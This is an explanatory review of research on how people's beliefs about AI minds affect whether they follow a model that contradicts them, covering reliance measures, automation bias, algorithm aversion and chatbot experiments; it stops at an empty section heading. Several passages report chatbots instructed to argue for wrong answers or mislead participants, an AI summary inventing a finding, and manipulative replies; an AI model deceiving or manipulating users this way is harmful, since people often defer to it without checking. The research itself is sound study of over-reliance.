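# How People's Beliefs About AI Minds Affect Whether They Heed a Model That Disagrees With Them

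## What people believe about AI models, and how heeding them is measured

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about medicine, law, schoolwork and their private lives. Sometimes the answer contradicts what a person already thinks, and the person must decide whether to change their mind, usually with no way to check how the model reached its answer. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study this decision, including whether it depends on what the person believes the model is, such as a program that predicts text, a searchable store of facts, or something that reasons.

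Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes one such disagreement. In April 2026 he asked Claude to summarise a study he had written, and Claude wrote that the study had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. He and Kirsten Jack had in fact run poetry workshops with two community groups and analysed the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in the paper. Illingworth knew at once that the summary was wrong, but he adds that nothing in it would have revealed the error to him if the paper had been someone else's.

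Few people have that advantage when they disagree with a model, and often the model is right and the person is wrong. The question is whether people's beliefs about what a model is affect what they do in those cases. To answer it, we have to distinguish what a person believes about AI, how much trust they report, and whether they change a decision. For example, someone can call ChatGPT a glorified autocomplete and still copy its answer.

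### Folk theories of language models

A folk theory is an informal, often unspoken account of how a system works, which people use to predict the system and decide how to treat it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not how sophisticated its holder is. A researcher can know the technical account and still fall back on a slogan. Some slogans began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, comes from a 2021 critique of the scale of language models, the sources of their training data and the harms of synthetic text. According to Lin, it became a folk theory once people took it out of that critique and used it as a complete description of the systems.

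A poll of 2,301 American adults in August 2025 measured how common some of these theories are. The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, ran the poll with Tavern Research, and Mishra (2026) reviewed the published data in *How do people think AI works?*. Asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt, 45% of respondents chose looking up the exact answer in a database, 28% chose guessing which words should come next, and 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses. The remaining 6% thought that a human in the background writes each answer. Regular chatbot users answered almost the same way, with 27% choosing next-word guessing and 44% choosing the database.

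Mishra counts next-word guessing as the correct answer. None of the four options mentions reasoning, so the poll doesn't measure how many people hold the reasoner view, the belief that a language model works problems out and so can have grounds for what it says. People who chose next-word guessing don't necessarily hold the pattern-matcher view, the belief that a model only reproduces statistical patterns in text and does not think, because they could also believe that models reason when they guess words.

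These theories give people different reasons to take a model's objection seriously. Someone who thinks the model is a database will take a contradiction to mean that a stored record conflicts with their memory, so giving way looks sensible. Someone who thinks it follows a script will take the contradiction as something a company wrote in advance. Someone who thinks it matches patterns has little reason to treat the contradiction as a judgment on the case at hand, while someone who thinks it reasons can ask for its grounds and weigh them. Mishra expects the database theory to produce unwarranted trust, and points out that only 51% of respondents understood that generative AI can make things up. This prediction about behaviour is plausible, but the figures behind it measure only beliefs.

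Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, with a smaller share using them for companionship. This is weak evidence of what they believe, since a person may confide in a chatbot while thinking it is only a program. The metaphors people choose for AI are slightly better evidence. *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that comparisons of AI to a teacher or a friend became more common over time (a correlation with time of .75 for each, where 1 is a perfect upward trend), while comparisons to a computer (−.92) and a search engine (−.63) became less common. Human-like metaphors were not always flattering. "Thief" went with low ratings for warmth and competence, while "library" went with high ratings for both. It is also unclear how many of the people choosing these metaphors were thinking of chatbots. In Pew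 Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of adults named chatbots as the first technology that AI brings to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction.

Interview and focus-group research suggests that one person can hold several of these theories and move between them. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which laypeople explained how chatbots work. The participants pieced their theories together from terms such as "machine learning", their own sessions with chatbots and analogies to familiar objects, and these theories shaped how they used the chatbot. Pieces from such different sources need not fit together.

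A nonsensical reply can change how a user thinks of the model. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises work on such replies by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro. Users with a computer-science background, or long experience of language models, took a strange reply as an error, went back to thinking of the model as a machine and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. Users also differ over who is responsible for manipulative replies. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed 34 people manipulative replies alongside neutral ones. Participants variously held the company, the model or the user responsible, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear.

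These beliefs are also hard to record because people may not mean what they say about chatbots. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes talking unironically about a chatbot's thoughts and wishes from talking about them ironically, much as readers discuss characters in a novel. He suspects that many users of companion chatbots fall somewhere in between, or do not know whether they mean it. So the belief a person reports on a questionnaire may differ from the one that influences them when a model disagrees.

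### Intelligence and experience

Crediting a model with a mind can mean two different things. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked people to compare the mental capacities of various characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The judgments fell along two dimensions, which the researchers named experience (capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure) and agency (capacities such as planning, memory and self-control).

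Research on language models uses the term intelligence for a close counterpart to agency. Intelligence attribution is crediting a system with capacities such as reasoning, planning, knowing and memory. Experience attribution is crediting it with feelings or sensations such as fear, pleasure or hope. Both are kinds of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, and many discussions use only that broader term. The difference matters a good deal in disagreements, because believing that a model can reason gives a person some reason to reconsider an answer when the model objects, whereas believing that it can suffer gives them a reason to be kind to it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish the two attributions for this purpose.

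In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming ran the most widely reported survey in this area, which concerns experience. They gave 300 US residents a description of consciousness and asked them about ChatGPT. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reported that two thirds of people think such tools have some degree of consciousness, but the answers support a weaker claim. As Shevlin describes the study, participants assigned a probability to ChatGPT having conscious experiences, and the two thirds are everyone who answered above zero, including people who thought it very unlikely but would not rule it out.

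Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that, in the same research, people who used such tools more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to them. It also reports that non-experts do not understand the concept of consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. Frequent use may lead people to see chatbots as conscious, or people who find a chatbot lifelike may use it more.

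Shevlin also reports a later survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. Believing this is stronger than giving it a probability above zero, although "at some point" could include a passing impression. The respondents said they believed it mostly because the chatbot's behaviour seemed to adapt to them, such as when it gradually changed its tone or asked an unprompted question, and less because it expressed sympathy. All these figures measure experience attribution and don't show whether anybody changed an answer because of it.

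### What "it predicts the next word" settles

The phrase is accurate as a description of the mechanism. During pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights so that, given a stretch of text, it assigns a high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. In use, the model returns a probability for every possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats. Developers usually train the same weights further on instructions and human preferences, which changes the probabilities, but the model still produces its output one token at a time.

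People disagree about what follows from this. Shevlin quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who says a language model is a statistical algorithm that "does not think or consider", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who compares the systems to autocomplete and denies that they have models of the world. The underlying argument is that if statistics fully explains a model's output, we don't need thinking to explain it.

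Shevlin finds this too quick, and replies by drawing on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A correct description at one level does not rule out a description at another. A person adding up a bill is still doing so even if we can fully describe the neurons firing in their head. Shevlin grants that some mental concepts are sensitive to how a system works inside. He thinks belief and desire are less so, and is therefore willing to consider limited versions of them for language models. He sets aside consciousness and the harder question of whether a model's internal states are genuinely about anything, so his argument does not settle whether models have minds for readers who think a mind requires either.

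Lin reaches a similar position from an engineering perspective, arguing that the pretraining objective does not determine what a finished system can do. GeneGPT, for example, connects a language model to genetics databases. Its language model still predicts tokens, but the system scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin is just as critical of the opposite slogan, and denies that current models have human-like understanding or unified beliefs, however fluent their prose.

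Whether a model thinks is also a separate question from whether it is reliable. A pocket calculator is nearly always right without thinking, and thinking doesn't stop people from often being wrong. Lin cites PaperQA2, an agent that searches and reads scientific papers, which reached 85.2% precision on questions about the literature, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Next-word prediction also produced the invented 27% in Illingworth's summary. Someone deciding whether to defer to a model would do better to know its record on similar questions, which can't be inferred from seeing it as a pattern-matcher or a reasoner.

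### The judge-advisor task

How much people say they rely on an AI model only loosely predicts their behaviour, so researchers who want to know whether people heed a model have to observe their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. This is a moderate correlation, with stated reliance accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the system.

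Most researchers use a judge-advisor task to measure whether people heed an AI. A person (the judge) answers a question, sees an answer from an AI (the advisor), and may then revise their own. Researchers need the first answer to distinguish people who changed their answer to match the AI's from people who already agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which used this kind of sequence. Of the 22, 20 recruited lay users or crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Findings about online participants judging unfamiliar problems may not apply to a doctor treating a patient.

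The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person abandons the first answer for the advisor's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives it as a formula under the name "switch fraction":

switch rate = switches to the advisor's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

It suits questions with a fixed set of answers. For numerical estimates, where a person can move part of the way, researchers use the weight of advice:

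weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a person first guesses that a river is 400 km long, sees a model's answer of 600 km, and settles on 450 km, the weight of advice is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first guess, because the gap between them is zero.

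That calculation doesn't use the true length of the river. To account for correctness, researchers distinguish over-reliance, which is following a machine when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting a machine when it is right. Automation bias (letting an automated aid replace one's own checking) can cause over-reliance, and algorithm aversion (preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs better) can cause under-reliance. But the older scoring method that Raees and Papangelis describe also counts people as over-relying when they start with a wrong answer, see the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it, even though the AI may not have influenced them.

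Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore counted only the disagreements in which one side was right. Their two ratios, in the form that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person changed to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

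RSR = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Both measures range from 0 to 1. A person who always defers to the model has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while a person who never does has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

### From reliance to accuracy

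RAIR and RSR combine into a formula for how well the person does after seeing the advice:

final accuracy ≈ P(both right) + P(person wrong, AI right) × RAIR + P(person right, AI wrong) × RSR

P stands for the share of all decisions that fall into each case. On a yes-or-no question, the person and the AI give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, and the person usually keeps it. The result can go either way only when they disagree, and RAIR and RSR are the shares of those disagreements that end with the right answer. The formula is approximate because people occasionally drop a right answer that the AI has just confirmed, or find the right one after both were wrong.

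An invented example of 100 yes-or-no decisions shows how it works, with RAIR and RSR both at 0.6.

| Before the person sees the advice | Decisions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 62 |
| Only the AI right | 23 | 23 × 0.6 = 13.8 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80.6 |

Alone, the person gets 62 + 8 = 70 decisions right and the AI gets 62 + 23 = 85. Together they get 80.6 right, so the advice helps the person, but copying every AI answer would have helped more. Switching to the AI's answer only when it was right would have given 93. Because the AI is right in most of the disagreements here, the person gains more by accepting more of its correct advice than by rejecting more of its wrong advice. Raising RAIR by 0.1 adds 2.3 right decisions, while raising RSR by 0.1 adds only 0.8. A person whose folk theory led them to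 dismiss every objection would stay at 70.

The switch rate in this example is 55%, because the person switches in 17 of the 31 disagreements, correctly in 13.8 and wrongly in 3.2. Another person who also switches 17 times, but abandons all 8 right answers and corrects only 9 of the 23 wrong ones, finishes with a score of 71. A third who makes all 17 switches where the AI is right finishes with 87. The same switch rate can therefore bring almost no benefit or a better score than the AI's own. A rate of 100% is no more informative. It yields 85 here, but if the person were right in 23 of the disagreements and the AI in 8, it would lower the person's score from 85 to 70.

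In experiments, one ratio can rise while the other falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares explanations that include examples with explanations that list the features behind the AI's answer, and with no explanation. RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with features alone. RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The ranges are wide, but the results suggest that examples made people more willing to defer whether or not the AI was right. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues had found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. A change in what people believe about a model could follow either pattern, or it could help them judge when to listen, and a switch rate would not distinguish these outcomes.

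Lin describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. Low RAIR could explain why physicians with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone, but so could a failure to get the better answer out of the model. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Clinicians scored 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Both trials measured performance, and Lin gives no figures on what the physicians took GPT-4 to be, so reluctance to defer to a text predictor is only one possible explanation of the first result.

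## Pilots who followed a faulty monitor, and forecasters who dropped a better model

Two of the best-known results in psychological research on machine advice seem to conflict. In the 1990s, students flying a simulated aircraft obeyed a computer even when their instruments showed that it was wrong. In experiments published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make better forecasts than they did became less willing to bet on it. A folk theory that machines do not make mistakes, and that a machine which does make one is broken, could explain why the students relied on a machine too much and the forecasters too little.

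### Automation bias in simulated flight

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the flight experiment in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short flights on a desktop simulator. Their main job was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

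The monitor failed to report six of the 100 events. Students who missed one of these events made an omission error, which means overlooking a problem because an automated aid did not report it. At another six events, the monitor gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students who followed it made a commission error, which means following an automated instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

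| Average per student | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the monitor was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | none given |
| Right responses to the other events (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Right responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same error rates as percentages. Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its false instructions. They still did better overall than students without the monitor, because it was right about the other 88 events. But their average score was almost the same as the monitor's, so they would have done about as well by always following it without checking the gauges.

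Only 3 of the 40 students who used the monitor called it completely reliable afterwards. On average, the students thought 82% of its instructions were correct. The true figure was 94%, so they relied on the monitor too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. Students who thought it had given more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −.44). But Skitka asked about this after the flights, and students who had caught the false instructions would naturally have counted more of them, so we can't tell whether doubt made students more careful or being careful gave them more reasons to doubt.

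Students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility for the map and gauges followed more of its false instructions, and this was the strongest correlation (.66). Many of these students had probably stopped checking the map and gauges. If so, they never knew that anything contradicted the monitor, whereas people in a judge-advisor task always see the disagreement.

Experienced pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer gave a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Their sensible stated belief about the computer did not predict what they had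 done. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that pilots also tended to "remember" signs that had not been there when they described how they had made such decisions, so they may sincerely believe that they checked.

These errors matter outside aviation because people often remain in charge of decisions that a machine could make. In a review of research on automation bias in decisions made with AI, Conti and Romeo (2025) note that full automation is often impractical in justice, business and healthcare. Adding another person or a reminder may not help much. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a co-pilot nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction reduced errors. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 but did not reduce omission errors.

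### Algorithm aversion after a visible error

Students in the flight simulator could miss the monitor's errors, but in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed people exactly how far a machine's forecasts were from the truth. In their first experiment, they asked 361 people to act as admissions officers and use real business students' applications to predict how well each student had done, as a percentile. A statistical model also predicted the students' percentiles from the same information.

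The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

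Participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not. The effect appeared in all four experiments that compared the two groups. Two of these used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

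The size of the effect varied. In the largest experiment, which used the airline task, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who expected the model to make more perfect forecasts than they would themselves. Of those who had not seen the model perform, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. These were different people, so the comparison does not show how many individuals would have changed their minds after seeing an error.

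The researchers also measured confidence, which helps to explain the choice. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. People who saw both sets of forecasts were about equally confident in the model (2.63) and in themselves (2.66). Most people with equal confidence bet on themselves, so the model had to seem better before most people would use it.

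People's confidence in their own forecasts also seemed to affect whether they used the model. In another experiment, some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than others were given. They were less likely to choose the model than participants under stricter rules. Their confidence in the model was about the same, but they were more confident in themselves (3.20 compared with 2.67). Someone who ignores a model's advice may therefore think well of the model but overestimate their own judgment.

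### Algorithm appreciation and the reasons for resistance

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that lay people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. This held for numerical estimates and for forecasts of which songs would become popular, so people do not distrust algorithms from the start. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's answer and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who discounted the advice and were less accurate as a result.

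This is consistent with the earlier experiments, despite the opposing names. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who had not yet seen any of the model's forecasts were more confident in it than in themselves. Participants were more likely to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts, in the final experiment, than over their own, in the first. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms, particularly when the alternative is somebody else, but to become more reluctant to use them when they see errors or have to give up their own answer.

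Researchers have proposed several beliefs that might explain the reluctance, including the belief that algorithms cannot learn. In four of their experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves, or the stranger, with the model on a scale from 1 (the model was much better) to 5 (the person was much better), with 3 meaning no difference. Participants rated people higher at learning from mistakes (between 3.67 and 3.91) and at improving with practice (between 3.63 and 3.85). This could explain why they forgave human errors, since someone who expects to improve has less reason to hold a bad forecast against themselves. But the ratings were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether these beliefs explained participants' choices.

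Another proposed explanation is that people believe algorithms cannot handle matters of taste. Logg and colleagues describe earlier research in which people relied on friends rather than recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective, and that presenting a task as more objective increased their trust. This is stronger evidence that a belief affects trust than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed how people saw the task and measured the effect.

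In medicine, Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2019) linked resistance to AI to the fear that it would overlook a patient's unique traits. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted it more. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies similarly thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually (rated 3.60 and 3.48 in two experiments), but not at treating each US state individually in the airline task (2.94 and 2.89). Yet participants also turned away from the model in the airline task after seeing its errors. The belief that machines overlook individual differences may therefore add to algorithm aversion in personal decisions, but aversion can arise without it.

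### Testing the belief in perfect machines

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) offered a more general explanation, that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out and lead people to trust it less than its record justifies. Logg and colleagues cite this research alongside the 2015 experiments as evidence that people turn to human judgment after seeing an algorithm err.

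In principle, this belief could produce both over-reliance and under-reliance, and the important difference between the two experiments would be whether the person finds out about the errors. A student who assumes that a monitor is always right has no reason to check the gauges, and so misses its errors and keeps trusting it. A forecaster who sees the true result each time notices the model's errors, concludes that it doesn't work and stops using it.

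The largest 2015 experiment provides some support for the first step. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6.0. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15, so seeing errors lowered an unrealistic expectation.

But participants were also unrealistic about themselves. Those who had not made practice forecasts expected to rank 16.7 states exactly right, and those who had expected 8.4, but the real figure was 2.2. Expectations for both the model and themselves were about half as high among people with experience, though only confidence in the model fell significantly in this experiment. After seeing the model's errors, people still expected a larger number of perfect forecasts from it than from themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that a desire for perfection does not fully explain the aversion, and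 that people learn more readily from a machine's mistakes than from a person's.

A follow-up by the same team, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people regard an imperfect machine as broken, because a small adjustment should not have satisfied them if they did. They may have wanted some control over the result, or a way to correct forecasts that looked wrong.

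The flight experiment counts against the other half of the theory, because the students knew that the monitor made mistakes and followed it anyway. A weaker theory fits more of the evidence. People expect machines to do better than people, they stop checking when checking takes effort, and seeing a failure lowers their opinion of a machine more than their opinion of a person. On this theory, the students relied too much on the monitor mainly because they didn't check it, and they need not have believed that machines are perfect.

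Research on ChatGPT also suggests that people heed advice to varying degrees. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people made numerical estimates and then saw ChatGPT's advice. They gave the advice more weight than their own first estimate, but relied on it less when an accompanying explanation hinted that it might be poor. The experiment measured how far people moved towards the advice, and the researchers inferred from this that such cues shape beliefs about AI.

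### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, using seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

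In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions randomly made it either give the right answer to a question or argue confidently for the tempting wrong one. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got only 45.8% of the questions right, so many of those who "followed" a tempting wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record a first answer, so nobody can calculate a switch rate or RAIR from their data. Accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. People with access to it got 71.0% of the questions right when it was accurate, about 25 percentage points more than people working alone,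 and 31.5% right when it was not, about 14 points less. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

A time limit made little difference to how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per question followed 72% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 75% for people with no limit. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group.

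The third experiment also tests the "broken machine" theory. Participants who received feedback could easily discover that the chatbot made mistakes. If they had regarded it as broken, they should have rejected more of its right answers too. Instead they followed 92% of them, slightly more than the 88% in the control group. Feedback and money together made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the experiment cannot separate their effects.

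Shaw and Nave measured people's trust in AI, but not what they thought an AI was. In the first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) describes people outsourcing their thinking to "what they see as an all-knowing machine", but the experiments did not test whether participants saw AI that way. Someone can trust a chatbot because it has been useful before, or follow it because working out the answer is tedious, without thinking that it knows everything.

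A related experiment leaves the same gap. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who saw AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even though the advice was almost always wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. The paper suggests three possible reasons, only the first of which depends on what people think of the AI: they may trust it, they may find it easier to commit once an answer is in front of them, or fluent text may suppress the uncertainty that would make them pause.

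### Assistants that are consistently wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments on how people respond when an assistant keeps making mistakes. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Depending on the participant's group, it defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always defended the answer the participant had rejected, so the share of participants who changed their answer in that conversation is a switch rate.

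| Share persuaded in the fifth conversation | Assistant always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: confident and right, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: confident and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

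"Feedback" means that participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Without it, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance. With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had misled them. The figures in the first two experiments are high partly because the fifth conversation was about a question on which participants were close to guessing, and about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, it was about the correct answer they were most sure of, and only about 3% would have switched by chance.

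Even with feedback, people continued to rely on the assistant after seeing it make an error. In the first experiment, participants went with the always-wrong assistant in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation. This fell to 35% in the fourth, then rose to 61% in the fifth, where participants were less sure of their answers. If they had thought that an assistant that makes errors is broken, they should have stopped listening much sooner.

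Jones and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the assistant. In the second experiment, participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant was incorrect, they rated the always-right one 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. Yet both assistants persuaded them at the same rate. As with the pilots and the false fire message, people's stated opinions of the machine were sounder than their decisions about when to follow it. In the first experiment, participants who used the always-wrong assistant also could not tell why it was wrong. They thought it about as likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes as that somebody had instructed it to mislead them, although it had in fact been instructed to mislead them.

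People who were more confident in their initial answer were less likely to follow the model, but mainly when that answer was right. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the model would mislead 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, but only 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Among people who were wrong, the chance that the model would correct them fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range of confidence.

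The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisors, who also argued for an assigned answer. The model won 83% of all conversations and the human advisors won 65%. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 78% of participants when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, giving a RAIR of 0.78 and an RSR of 0.37. Human advisors had a RAIR of 0.65 and an RSR of 0.67. Participants therefore accepted more good corrections from the model but also gave up more right answers. If these rates held elsewhere, people would do better with the model than with a human advisor only when the model was right in more than about 70% of disagreements.

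The model's advantage may have come from its arguments rather than from what people believed about it. The researchers did not reveal whether an advisor was a person or a machine, and asked participants to guess at the end. Nearly everyone who had talked to the model guessed correctly, so too few mistook it for a person to allow a useful comparison. But 53% of those who had talked to a person believed it was an AI, and human advisors persuaded them at about the same rate as those who guessed correctly (51% and 47%). The model's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisors' and used far more mathematics. When defending a right answer, the model made false statements in 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for people.

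## A self-driving car with a name, and a chatbot with a warm tone

Companies often give AI products a name, a voice or a friendly manner, and critics worry that these features make people trust a machine more than they should. If so, these features should also make people more willing to accept a correction when the machine is right.

Researchers use "anthropomorphism" to mean both a machine's humanlike features and what people conclude from them. A name, a voice or an emoji is a surface cue, which a designer can add without changing what the machine can do. Intelligence attribution and experience attribution are beliefs a user may form in response to such cues. A driver who hears a car speak could conclude that it can plan ahead, that it has feelings, both, or neither.

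### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, randomly assigned 100 people to three groups in a driving simulator. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and told them what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female, and had it deliver nearly the same script in a recorded human voice.

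After a first drive of about six minutes, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. They also rated their trust in it. During a second drive, the researchers staged an unavoidable crash in which another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers measured how much each driver's heart rate rose, and students rated how startled the drivers looked on video. Waytz and colleagues treated staying calm as a behavioural sign of trust.

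| Average score | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental capacities (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Stated trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calm during the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the crash | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The last three rows use standardised scores, on which 0 is roughly the average for all participants. People credited Iris with more mental capacities than the unnamed self-driving car and stayed calmer when Iris crashed. They also blamed Iris less, although the other driver was clearly at fault in every case. But the name and voice did not significantly raise stated trust. Most of the increase in stated trust came from the car driving itself.

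Nobody in this experiment had to choose between the car's judgment and their own, so it doesn't show whether people would heed Iris in a disagreement. Calm is also an indirect measure of trust, since a friendly voice might relax somebody who has no opinion of the car's driving. Waytz and colleagues did find that ratings of the car's mental capacities statistically explained the differences in overall trust. But that analysis included the ordinary car, so the result partly reflects the unsurprising fact that people think a self-driving car is smarter than an ordinary one and trust it more to drive.

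### Human-like advisors that make mistakes

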